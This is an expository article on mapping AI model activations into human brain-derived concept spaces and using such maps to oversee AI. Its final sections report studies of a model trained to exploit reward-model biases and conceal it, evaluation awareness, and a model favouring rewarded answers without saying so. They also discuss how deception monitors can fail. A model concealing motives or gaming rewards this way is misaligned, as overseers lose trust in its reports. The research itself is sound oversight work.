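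A model can beat a person at linear prediction partly because the person's prediction relies on one noisy recording. The researchers also predicted each person from the average of the other nine, which removes much of the noise. This gave a substantially higher reference score, which they suggest may be a better target for models. In the study by Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, other people still beat every model at ridge regression, possibly because the encoders had already cleaned up the brain data.

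The paper's main contribution is a test of how brain regions relate to one another. The researchers used one person's activity in a region, such as the primary visual cortex, to predict another person's activity in all 19 regions. The 19 scores form that region's alignment pattern. Each region's pattern was very similar across people but differed from other regions' patterns. For six regions, the alignment pattern also resembled the pattern of nerve-fibre connections in scans of 1,065 other people more than chance would explain.

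The researchers then calculated the same kind of pattern for the models and correlated it with the human one. No model's pattern matched the human one as closely as people's patterns matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest overall scores, matched the human pattern poorly in most regions. For most regions, few models were among the best on both tests.

The example with the dog and the van shows how this can happen. Add a later brain area that responds with 1 to animals and 0 to vans, whatever the light:

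| Compared with a person's brain | Linear prediction of early area | Linear prediction of later area | Distance correlation with early area | Distance correlation with later area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's early area | Perfect | None | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| The model's layer | Perfect | Perfect | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model predicts the early area as well as another person's early area does, but it also predicts the later area, which the other person's early area cannot. One layer of the model represents both brightness and animals, which the brain represents in separate areas. Linear prediction of a single area cannot detect this difference, because the linear map can ignore any model features that the area doesn't represent.

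*Only Brains Align with Brains* therefore distinguishes a tool for predicting brain activity from a model of how the brain computes. The tool may be enough for an overseer who wants to know whether a model's state contains the information "there is an animal here", even if the model stores brightness alongside it. That mixing becomes a problem if the overseer infers what the model represents from the brain region it resembles. For instance, the overseer might take resemblance to a region that handles social scenes as a sign that the model is representing people, but a layer that predicts every region will resemble that one too.

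The raw scores were also low. V-JEPA 2's distances correlated with those in the primary visual cortex at only 0.22. The researchers point out that there are many ways for a model to align poorly with the brain and only a few for it to align well, so small differences between low scores may mean little.

### Meaning across languages

Comparing languages gives a cleaner test of whether brains and models share concepts rather than surface features, because a translation keeps the meaning and changes the sounds. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) used brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, French or Chinese. The researchers split the story into 1,649 matching sentences and gave each version to a BERT model trained only on that language.

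They first compared the models with one another by fitting a rotation between two models on half the sentences and testing it on the rest. After rotation, the correlation between the two models' vectors was up to 0.154 higher than for untrained copies, and this difference peaked in the later middle layers. This shows that the models share some structure, but not much.

They then fitted a linear map from the English model to each English listener's brain responses, and did the same for the other two languages. They compared the predictions for a new part of the story with the average responses of people who had heard it in another language. Predictions for English listeners also worked for French and Chinese listeners, in nearly the same regions and only slightly less accurately. The drop in accuracy was significant mainly in areas that process sound. So the part of the brain response that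 BERT can predict depends largely on the story's meaning and is shared across languages.

Zada and colleagues also tested a single model trained on about 100 languages. They fitted it to English listeners' brain activity using the English text, then replaced the text with translations into 57 other languages. The closer a language was to English in the model, the better its translation predicted the English listeners' brain activity (a correlation of 0.87). The result was similar for French, but less clear for Chinese. The shared space therefore still partly reflects which language the text is in. Zada and colleagues acknowledge that *The Little Prince* is an easy case, because it is written for young readers and was translated by professionals who aimed to preserve its meaning.

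If capable models converge on human concepts, larger ones should match brains better. A review by López-Cardona and colleagues describes several studies that found this, and one in which the brain-match score rose with the logarithm of model size. But larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a linear map more variables for predicting brain activity. When Yi-Chien Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained copies of the same size, the benefit of scale shrank or reversed. In another study in the review, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. The review nevertheless concludes that the evidence broadly supports convergence. It also finds that the middle layers usually match the brain better than the final ones, so an overseer who read only a model's last layer would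 probably miss its most human-like states.

### Where language models and people differ

An overall score can hide the concepts on which a model and people disagree. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) looked for such differences in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity and tracks changes in it far faster than fMRI. They recorded a speaker telling eight stories in Mandarin, then 22 people listening to them. Separately, 20 people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten scales, including space, time, emotion, animacy (how alive something is) and socialness.

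The researchers used the ratings to estimate the part of the speaker's brain activity that corresponded to each scale. They then tested how well these estimates predicted the listeners' activity, after controlling for the sounds of speech. This measures how much the speaker and listeners share a response to meaning. Ratings from every model predicted the listeners' activity about as well as human ratings did, and better than random ratings.

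These scores were equal, but the organisation behind them differed. Hong and colleagues compared how the ten scales related to one another across pairs of regions in the speaker's and listener's brains. Larger models matched the human pattern more closely, but not fully. The largest differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness. The results for emotion overlapped least with those from human ratings, and larger models did no better on emotion than smaller ones.

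Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn these concepts partly through their bodies and their dealings with others, which a model trained on text lacks. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The study also used only the models' ratings of isolated words, not their activations, so a model's internal concept of anger could be more human than its ratings suggest. The newest of the five models, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025, and current models may do better.

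Even so, the result is a concern for oversight. Whether a model is planning to deceive someone depends on who is acting, what they want and how others will feel about it. Those concepts are close to the scales on which the models differed most from people, and the overall prediction score did not reveal these differences.

### Matching human judgments of similarity

Researchers can also learn about human concepts by asking people to judge similarity. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. An AI model can do the same task if researchers find the two pictures whose vectors are most similar and count the third as the model's choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) measures how often a model's choices match people's and calls this the model's odd-one-out accuracy. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33%. Larger image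 classifiers named objects more accurately but did not consistently match people's choices more often.

Suppose a model has one axis for how green something is and another for how animal-like it is. It places a lizard at (3, 2), a leaf at (3, 0) and a dog at (0, 2). The lizard is 2 units from the leaf and 3 from the dog, so the model picks the dog as the odd one out. Most people would pick the leaf. The model already has the information about animals, but it gives greenness too much weight. If researchers halve the greenness axis, the lizard is only 1.5 units from the dog and still 2 from the leaf, so the model picks the leaf too.

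*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) found real cases like this. One vision model placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their colour, texture or background. The researchers tried to correct such errors by changing the models themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature* in November.

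The researchers had too few human judgments to retrain large models directly, so they first made a teacher model. They took a large vision model and fitted a linear map, plus a shift, so that its similarities matched people's choices in the THINGS collection of object pictures. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of new choices, close to the maximum of 66.7% set by disagreement among people. They then used the teacher to label a huge number of picture triplets and trained other models to reproduce its answers. Because these models learned from an AI's imitation of human judgment, the researchers had to check them against new answers from people.

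For this check they collected a new set of judgments, called *Levels*, with three kinds of triplet:

| Kind of triplet | Models before training | Models after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| A boundary between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models improved most on broad categories, where they had been worst. Before training, they captured a good deal about where one category ends and the next begins, but much less about how distant categories relate. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that AI models are more alike in which items they place close together than in the larger distances between items.

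The researchers compared each model with the majority answer, which smooths out individual quirks, while the last column reflects how much individual people agree. So the scores above human agreement don't mean that the models understand similarity better than people do.

The trained models also resembled people in their uncertainty. The researchers measured how evenly a model's similarities were spread over the three possible pairs, and compared this with how long people took to answer. For broad categories, training raised the correlation from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The models also became more similar to one another and got better at most tests of learning a category from a single example.

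General-purpose models did not already have this structure. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images, did about as well as the better vision models had done before training, or slightly better, but worse than the trained vision models. Both Gemini models have since been superseded.

### What brain recordings and judgments each capture

A judgment combines everything a person knows about the pictures into one choice, which reflects the similarities they consider important when asked. Brain recordings give a separate geometry for each region, so two photographs can be close together in an area that responds to animals and far apart in one that responds to light and shade. Judgments are more direct evidence for an overseer who wants to know whether a model groups a bribe with gifts or with thefts. Recordings are more useful for studying how a concept develops across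 stages of processing, or for following a listener through a story without interrupting them.

Judgments are cheaper to collect than brain scans because people can give them online, but each answer contains little information. A thousand pictures produce a thousand pattern vectors in a scanner, but they allow about 166 million odd-one-out questions of three pictures each. Researchers can ask only a tiny fraction of these questions, so Muttenthaler and colleagues needed a teacher model to fill in the rest.

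A model that matches human brain activity doesn't necessarily match human judgments, or vice versa. For example, a vision model can predict the activity of an early visual area well and still group a lizard with a leaf when people would not.

For concepts such as intention and deceit, human judgments are probably a better place to start than brain scans. Researchers could ask thousands of people which of three short descriptions is the odd one out, for example a bluff, a broken promise and an honest mistake, then check whether the same description is the outlier in a model's activations. They could reserve brain scans for cases where the model's result differs from the majority's choice, or where people take a long time to decide.

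## Differences that alignment leaves over, and concepts with no human counterpart

After hyperalignment, people who watch the same film still respond somewhat differently, and when researchers map an AI model into a human common space, part of the model's state may not fit there. Some of the remaining differences between people are informative, not just noise.

### Reliable differences between people

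*Reliable individual differences in fine-grained cortical functional architecture* (Feilong, Nastase and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the differences that remain after hyperalignment are stable. Twenty people watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner. The researchers built the common space from 11 other people's data, used the first half of the film to fit each viewer's map to that space, and measured differences only in the second half.

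In each small disc of cortex, they correlated the responses of every pair of people, which gave 190 similarity scores. They did this separately for the third and last quarters of the film, then correlated the two sets of scores. This correlation, the reliability of the differences, is high if people who resemble each other in one quarter also do so in the other, and near zero if the differences are random.

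| Measure | Reliability with anatomical alignment | Reliability after hyperalignment | Discs where hyperalignment raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses over time | 0.540 | 0.693 | 82.1% |
| Functional connectivity | 0.799 | 0.861 | 72.7% |
| Representational geometry | 0.472 | 0.601 | 77.5% |

Hyperalignment made the differences between people's brain responses smaller, as intended, but also more consistent across scenes. With anatomical alignment, two people can seem to differ only because their brains are laid out differently. Suppose a voxel in Ana's brain responds to faces, while the voxel in the same place in Ben's brain responds to houses. The two voxels respond similarly in scenes that show both faces and houses and differently in scenes that show only one, so the apparent difference between Ana and Ben changes with the film. Hyperalignment removes many of these mismatches, and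 the remaining differences depend less on the scene.

Most of the gain came from fine detail. When the researchers averaged the responses within each disc, reliability hardly changed (0.496 before hyperalignment and 0.528 after). When they removed the average and kept only the pattern around it, reliability rose from 0.415 to 0.660.

A reliable difference need not affect how someone thinks. A person whose scans were noisy throughout would also look consistently unlike everyone else, and both quarters of the film came from the same scanning session. A link to something measured outside the scanner is better evidence, and Feilong, Guntupalli and Haxby (2021), in *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, found one. They used 876 people from the Human Connectome Project and combined each person's results on ten cognitive tests into one score for general intelligence.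 They then predicted the score from the functional connectivity of one cortical region at a time, always testing on a family that they had left out when fitting the model. The table gives the share of the variance in intelligence that the predictions explained, averaged over 360 regions:

| Connectivity used for prediction | Scans during tasks | Scans at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail, hyperaligned | 27.3% | 19.8% |
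| Fine detail, without hyperalignment | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| Averages between regions | 14.9% | 8.1% |

The best figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between predicted and actual scores. What all 876 people share cannot predict who scores higher, so the prediction must come from the differences that remain after alignment. The correlation doesn't show that those differences make anyone more intelligent.

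These differences lie inside the common space. A map into fewer dimensions also leaves a residual outside that space. Haxby and colleagues report that their 35-dimensional space accounted for 58% of the variance in responses to the film. Some of the remaining 42% is surely scanner noise, but the figure doesn't show how much. An AI model's residual, by contrast, is always something the model computed, though it may not affect the model's behavior.

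### A state that looks ordinary

Suppose a layer of a model has three units, and the common space holds only the first two dimensions. The map is a matrix P with columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). It takes the model's state a = (1, 1, 5) to aP = (1, 1). If people's patterns for a polite request cluster around (1, 1), the overseer will conclude that the model is representing a polite request. The states (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −5) would give the same reading.

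Mapping the reading back into the model's coordinates gives aPPᵀ = (1, 1, 0), so the residual is (0, 0, 5). Its share of the squared length is

‖a − aPPᵀ‖² / ‖a‖² = 25/27,

or about 93%. The overseer has an unremarkable reading based on 7% of the state. Every reading should therefore come with the size of its residual, since the position in the common space gives no hint of it.

The share needs a baseline, because if the third unit is close to 5 for every input, a residual of 93% is normal for this layer and gives no information about this particular state. Researchers should subtract the layer's average activation first, then compare the residual with its usual range on ordinary text. A share far above that range would suggest that the map may not be valid for the input. Keeping all three dimensions wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The 5 would lie on an axis along which human patterns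 hardly vary, and the nearest human pattern might still be a polite request at (1, 1, 0). The overseer would then need to know the distance to that pattern, which is 5.

A small residual doesn't prove that the label is right. The state (1, 1, 0.1) has a residual of only 0.5%, but if all the polite requests used for labelling were also short, the position (1, 1) may represent brevity. The missing part may also have a large effect despite its size, for example if a later layer multiplies the third unit by 100. Similarly, Haxby and colleagues reported that the contrast between faces and objects accounted for only 7% of the variance in ventral temporal responses to the film. A common space that lost this contrast would have a slightly larger residual, but it would no longer separate faces from objects.

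### Three reasons a concept may not map

A large residual shows that the map has missed something, but there are several possible reasons:

- **People lack the concept.** The model may have found a regularity that nobody has noticed.
- **People divide the same ground differently.** A model might have a single feature for green living things, which covers lizards and leaves but not dogs. People understand "green" and "living" but rarely treat the combination as a category.
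- **The stimuli never evoked it.** Everyone knows what a bluff is, but a map fitted on nature films may have no place for one.

When people and machines divide concepts differently, the relations between other concepts can also change. *Concept frustration* (2026) calls a machine concept "frustrating" when it makes known human concepts relate in ways people wouldn't expect. For instance, people might place generosity far from manipulation, while a model with a concept for gifts that create a debt places them close together. In the paper's experiments, adding a frustrating concept to the human set rearranged the learned representations of the known concepts and made the human and machine geometries consistent again. Resolving a mismatch therefore sometimes means revising how existing human concepts relate, as well as adding new ones.

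To tell the three reasons apart, researchers could collect inputs that strongly activate the unmapped direction, along with similar inputs that don't. They would set some of each aside and use the rest in the following tests, in this order:

| Test, scored on the inputs set aside | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Show people the inputs, add their responses to the fitting data, and fit the map again | The original stimuli never evoked the concept |
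| Predict the direction from a simple combination of existing human labels | People divide the same ground differently |
| Teach people from labelled examples and see whether they sort new ones better than before | People lacked the concept but can learn it |

The combination of labels has to be simple because a complicated enough formula could reproduce almost any direction. Before teaching anyone the concept, researchers should ask people to sort the inputs unaided. If people can, they already have the concept, and the scanner probably failed to pick it up. If every test fails, the concept may be beyond human reach, the teaching may have been poor, or the direction may not stand for anything.

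*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the teaching test to Donald Michie, who in 1988 distinguished three degrees of machine learning. A weak learner only improves its predictions, while a strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates what it has learned to people, and is judged by whether they can then use it correctly, not by how clear the explanation sounds.

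### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess provides the best evidence that a machine can have concepts people lack. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted accurately from its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

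AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones. They looked for a direction that used as few units as possible and on which the preferred continuation scored at least as high as the worse one at every step. This produced many candidate directions, which they filtered in two ways.

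One filter kept only the concepts that another AI could learn. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions involving a given concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The other filter measured novelty, using residuals much like the one in the example above. The researchers fed human games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then rebuilt each concept vector v from k directions of each kind and calculated

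novelty = ‖v − v_human‖² − ‖v − v_AZ‖²,

where v_human and v_AZ are the best reconstructions. For example, suppose that human games vary along the first two of three dimensions and AlphaZero's along the last two. The concept (0, 0, 1) then has a residual of 1 with the human directions and 0 with AlphaZero's, so its novelty is 1. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed another 27.1%.

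This score compares only games, and an idea may be missing from human games because players know it and reject it, so the researchers also tested people. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each of them three or four concepts. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

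| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were so few players and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Studying AlphaZero's play may also have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers checked for general learning in the AI students by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

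In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The advanced pawn leaves the enemy king weak enough to justify sacrificing the queen several moves later. Strong players know all these devices, but the combination surprised them, and one described a related plan as "not natural". The example is therefore somewhere between a concept people lack and a different way of dividing up ideas they already have. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero learned different associations.

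The players never received a name or description for any concept, and the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Learning a concept this way is enough for playing better chess, but an overseer would need to recognise the concept in a model's activations and know what it implies. In most areas, there is also no trusted program to mark the answers.

### New words for machine concepts

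*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for such concepts. If researchers find a neuron that tracks something like sentiment and call it the "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it matches the human idea. A new word reminds them that the two probably differ. It is also shorter than a description and easier to combine with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

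Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. They put the word into prompts, pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and adjust only the vector for the new word until the model is more likely to produce the preferred responses. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

Most of their experiments teach a human idea to the model, but one teaches humans about the model, which is what an overseer would need. They had Gemma, a language model from Google, score its own responses, and trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a recipe that was extremely "not good" in this new sense, Gemma refused. Refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest, so the word had revealed something about the model's standards. But the effect was small. On Gemma's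 own scale, responses averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for extremely good ones and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

A follow-up shows how an existing word can mislead. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to produce one-sentence answers, then asked a small version of Gemma for synonyms, and one it gave was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't take it as a request to be brief.

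They found this by replacing the new word with each description and checking whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. Gemma's own longer descriptions of the words closed 83%, and the best single synonyms closed 39%. But for a word that made the model overuse "like", the description closed only 32% of the gap, although the word itself closed all of it.

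An overseer could treat an unmapped direction the same way. They would train a new word on responses produced while the direction was strongly active, ask the model to describe the word, and accept the description only if it had the same effect as the word. So far the evidence comes mostly from simple concepts that people chose in advance, such as flattery and length, so there is little evidence that the method works for concepts that people find hard to grasp.

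### Would any capable learner find the same concepts?

How often overseers meet concepts with no human counterpart depends partly on whether capable learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, holds that they do. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* explains that, under this hypothesis, the information about a system that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself, and a wide variety of minds will learn to summarise that information in roughly the same simple ways.

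*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates the argument with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse can't track every hair on the cat and doesn't need to, because the movement of a single hair has no predictable effect on it. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, and would matter to almost any other creature or machine nearby, whatever its goals. If most minds have to predict similar things and can store only a little information, they should keep similar information. AlphaZero's human-like chess concepts fit this argument, as does the partial convergence between AI models.

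The first objection to the hypothesis concerns the word "similar". Chan and colleagues describe a rotating gear, which one system might represent by its speed and its temperature, while another might track only a weighted sum of the two. The weights could take any value, so there is a continuous range of possible concepts. For the hypothesis to hold, most minds must settle on a few distinct options from this range, which is a stronger claim than that they all discard the same useless details. The evidence from artificial networks is mixed, and Chan and colleagues cite a study in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations.

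Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that convergence will continue as AI improves. They argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but should widen again once machines surpass human knowledge. The chess results support both convergence and divergence, because AlphaZero learned many human concepts and apparently went beyond them.

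Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a translation is guaranteed. Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has concepts that fully account for how the parts are related. The AI's concept is certain to be a function of the person's concepts, whatever those are, exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Given the concept's value, neither part provides any further information about the other.
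- Each part alone is enough to work out the concept's value.

The temperature of a gas meets both conditions for two distant regions of the gas. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region give no more information about those in the other, and the temperature can be determined from either region. The exact bias of a coin fails the second condition, because two batches of 1,000 flips are independent given the bias, but neither batch determines it exactly. A person who remembered the first batch would have a full account of what the batches share, but still couldn't calculate the AI's value for the bias. The theorem also covers approximate cases.

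Concepts that meet the theorem's conditions do not always exist, and concepts that don't meet them may or may not translate. The assumption of equal predictions is also a serious limit, because the theorem does not cover an AI that predicts something better than people do. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation could be far too complicated for a rotation or a linear map to capture.

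The success of hyperalignment between people is only weak evidence that AI concepts map onto human ones, because people have so much else in common. They share a brain anatomy, similar childhoods, and bodies that get tired, hungry and hurt. Hyperalignment itself relies on the shared anatomy, because it matches only nearby patches of cortex. An AI model has no such anatomy, childhood or body, although a language model learns from text written by people who have all three. AlphaZero learned without human games, and presumably acquired human chess concepts because it played by the same rules as people. Nothing comparable would lead a model to the human concepts of pain or embarrassment, except what people have written about them.

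## Could such a map be used to oversee an AI system?

Developers often monitor an AI model by reading what it writes, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that this may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An overseer would therefore like to read the model's activations directly.

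Suppose a company lets a language model negotiate with its suppliers by email and wants a warning whenever the model intends to mislead someone. Its researchers look for that intention in a common space built from recordings of human brain activity.

### From stimuli to a warning

The researchers need a wide range of stimuli, as the film experiments showed. Some of these have to make people intend to mislead, because someone who reads about a liar can understand the lie without telling one. Participants could play a bargaining game in the scanner and mislead their opponent on some turns. On other turns they would make honest mistakes, keep a secret or refuse to answer. The model would play the same game. Because players make their own choices, the researchers would have to pair turns by what each player did as well as by the situation. Hyperalignment works well for people who watch the same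 film, but nobody appears to have shown that it works for intentions that people form themselves.

Recording a model's activations is easy, but researchers have to choose which layer to record, and a bad choice can hide what they are looking for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The paper's tool, which translates activations into text, revealed the motive at a layer just before the model's midpoint. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, it revealed only some of the habits that the motive had produced.

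Next, the researchers build the common space from the people's data and fit a map from the model into it. This is known to work far better than chance for pictures, though a model matches a person much less closely than another person does. There is no comparable result for intentions.

The researchers next find the direction in the common space that separates the misleading turns from the others, then find the matching direction in the model. The closest existing attempt, *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025), used magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 12 people listening to stories. Andric measured how closely the rhythms at different sensors were synchronized, then predicted these patterns from three features of the text: how common each word was, its part of speech, and how much it changed a GPT model's representation of the text. Andric averaged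 the predictions for each word to build an "atlas" of brain patterns, used a statistical method to extract 20 axes from it, and fitted a linear map from the activations of TinyLlama, a small language model, to these axes. For four axes, the map's predictions for new words correlated with the atlas at 0.24 to 0.62.

Andric then added the model's direction for one axis to its activations while it wrote. This axis was linked to word frequency. The table compares it with other directions, using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between averages in units of the typical spread:

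| Direction added to the activations | Shift towards common words (d) |
|---|---|
| Difference between activations for common and rare words | 1.67 |
| Brain-derived axis | 0.92 |
| Random direction | −0.02 |
| Direction from a classifier trained on word frequency | −0.30 |

The brain-derived direction worked and, unlike the other directions, slightly improved the fluency of the text. But a direction derived simply by comparing common and rare words, without brain data, had almost twice the effect. The brain's contribution to the axis is also doubtful. Every pattern in the atlas is predicted from features of the text, so the recordings determine only how those features combine. When Andric left word frequency out of the features, the new axis had a correlation of only 0.19 with the original. An axis for living and non-living things depended less on frequency, but adding that axis changed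 the share of words for living things only slightly (d = 0.17). The procedure can therefore go from brain recordings to changes in a model's behaviour, but so far only for simple properties of words.

Suppose the company nevertheless has a working label. For each new email, it would record the model's position along the direction, the distance to the nearest human patterns and the size of the residual. Even if the reading is accurate, most of its warnings could be false, because the model probably misleads people rarely. If 100 of 100,000 emails are misleading, and the reading catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest ones, it will produce 90 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the warnings would be right. For half to be right, it could flag only about one honest email in 1,100.

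A warning of this kind would justify little more than holding an email back for a closer look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example of a good response. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and their tool indicated that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker from early in the prompt. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when they replaced it with champagne. The tool's output led them to suspect faulty training data, which they later confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

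### What the reading would have to get right

Before relying on such a reading, an overseer should require four things:

- The reading is correct in cases where the truth is known.
- It remains correct for material unlike the stimuli used to fit the map.
- Changing the mapped direction changes the model's behaviour as the label predicts.
- The reading still works after further training, or the researchers can detect that it no longer does.

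It is hard to test whether a map reveals a model's hidden aims, because nobody can look up what a model intends. One solution is to train a model to have a particular hidden aim. One such model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, whose training included invented research on 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate the model using their translation tool, the agent could find the hidden motive without seeing the training data. Researchers could test a brain-based map in the same way, though a motive they plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

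Where the truth is unknown, researchers can still check whether a reading changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. Their tool flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, including seven tests in which the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rates are useful only for comparison, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model sees a 20% chance that it is being tested. On one test, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than a search for written mentions of being tested did, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

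To check the second requirement, the company could test the map on examples of deception that it held back when fitting the map. It should also test the map on other tasks, such as programming, because a map that detects misleading moves in a bargaining game may miss a misleading comment in a program.

Retraining can move any activation, so the company should rerun a fixed set of known cases after every update. If the readings get worse, it can show the new model the original stimuli and fit its map again. It doesn't need to repeat the brain scans, which are the expensive part, because the human side of the space hasn't changed. Refitting may not always be necessary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their tool transfer well between versions of a model with different further training, although they didn't study this carefully.

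### Correlation and causal tests

A map into the common space captures which model states go with which brain states, so it can confuse two things that always occur together in the stimuli. For example, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) reports that language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. They can do this because longer written words usually contain more speech sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters can predict a brain region that tracks the sounds. When Toneva's group disrupted the information about word length inside the model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

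The same confusion could affect the company's label. Suppose that one unit in the model responds to secrets and another to plans to mislead, and that in the bargaining game the two always occur together:

| Situation | Secret unit | Mislead unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary turn in the game | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading turn in the game | 1 | 1 |
| New email about a surprise party | 1 | 0 |

A map that uses only the secret unit and a map that uses only the other unit both fit the game perfectly, but they give different results for the surprise party. More varied stimuli would solve the problem only if the researchers thought of the right ones. Changing the activations is a more direct test. If the researchers set the secret unit to zero on a misleading turn and the model still misleads its opponent, the secret unit isn't what drives the behaviour.

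In general, researchers can remove a direction u of length 1 from an activation vector a, or strengthen it:

a − (a·u)u, or a + αu

where a·u is the inner product and α sets the strength. If the label is right, removing the direction should make the model mislead people less often without affecting its other abilities, and strengthening it should have the opposite effect. A random direction of the same size should do neither. If the map is a rotation, its transpose gives the direction u in the model's coordinates. With a more flexible map, the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the one that produces it, as the classifier in Andric's experiment shows.

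Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, ran a clear test of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended to do harm. The drop alone could have meant that the model was confused or that it was withholding the answer. They traced it to features for harm and refusal, which together made the model pay less attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the model still had the information it needed, and the feature had the effect expected from its label.

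A more demanding test is to change what a model represents and predict the consequence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, in a prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took their tool's description of the model's state, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's state made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by making the word "odd" more likely. But small changes to the prompt could make the model's original preference for even numbers disappear.

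These experiments can mislead too. In another test, the researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the change worked only about half the time. A failed intervention doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the reading may have been correct but taken at the wrong layer. A successful one doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction either. Andric's brain-derived direction and the simple word comparison were almost at right angles, yet both made common words more frequent. Strengthening a direction shows only that it can produce a behaviour, so researchers should also remove it to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

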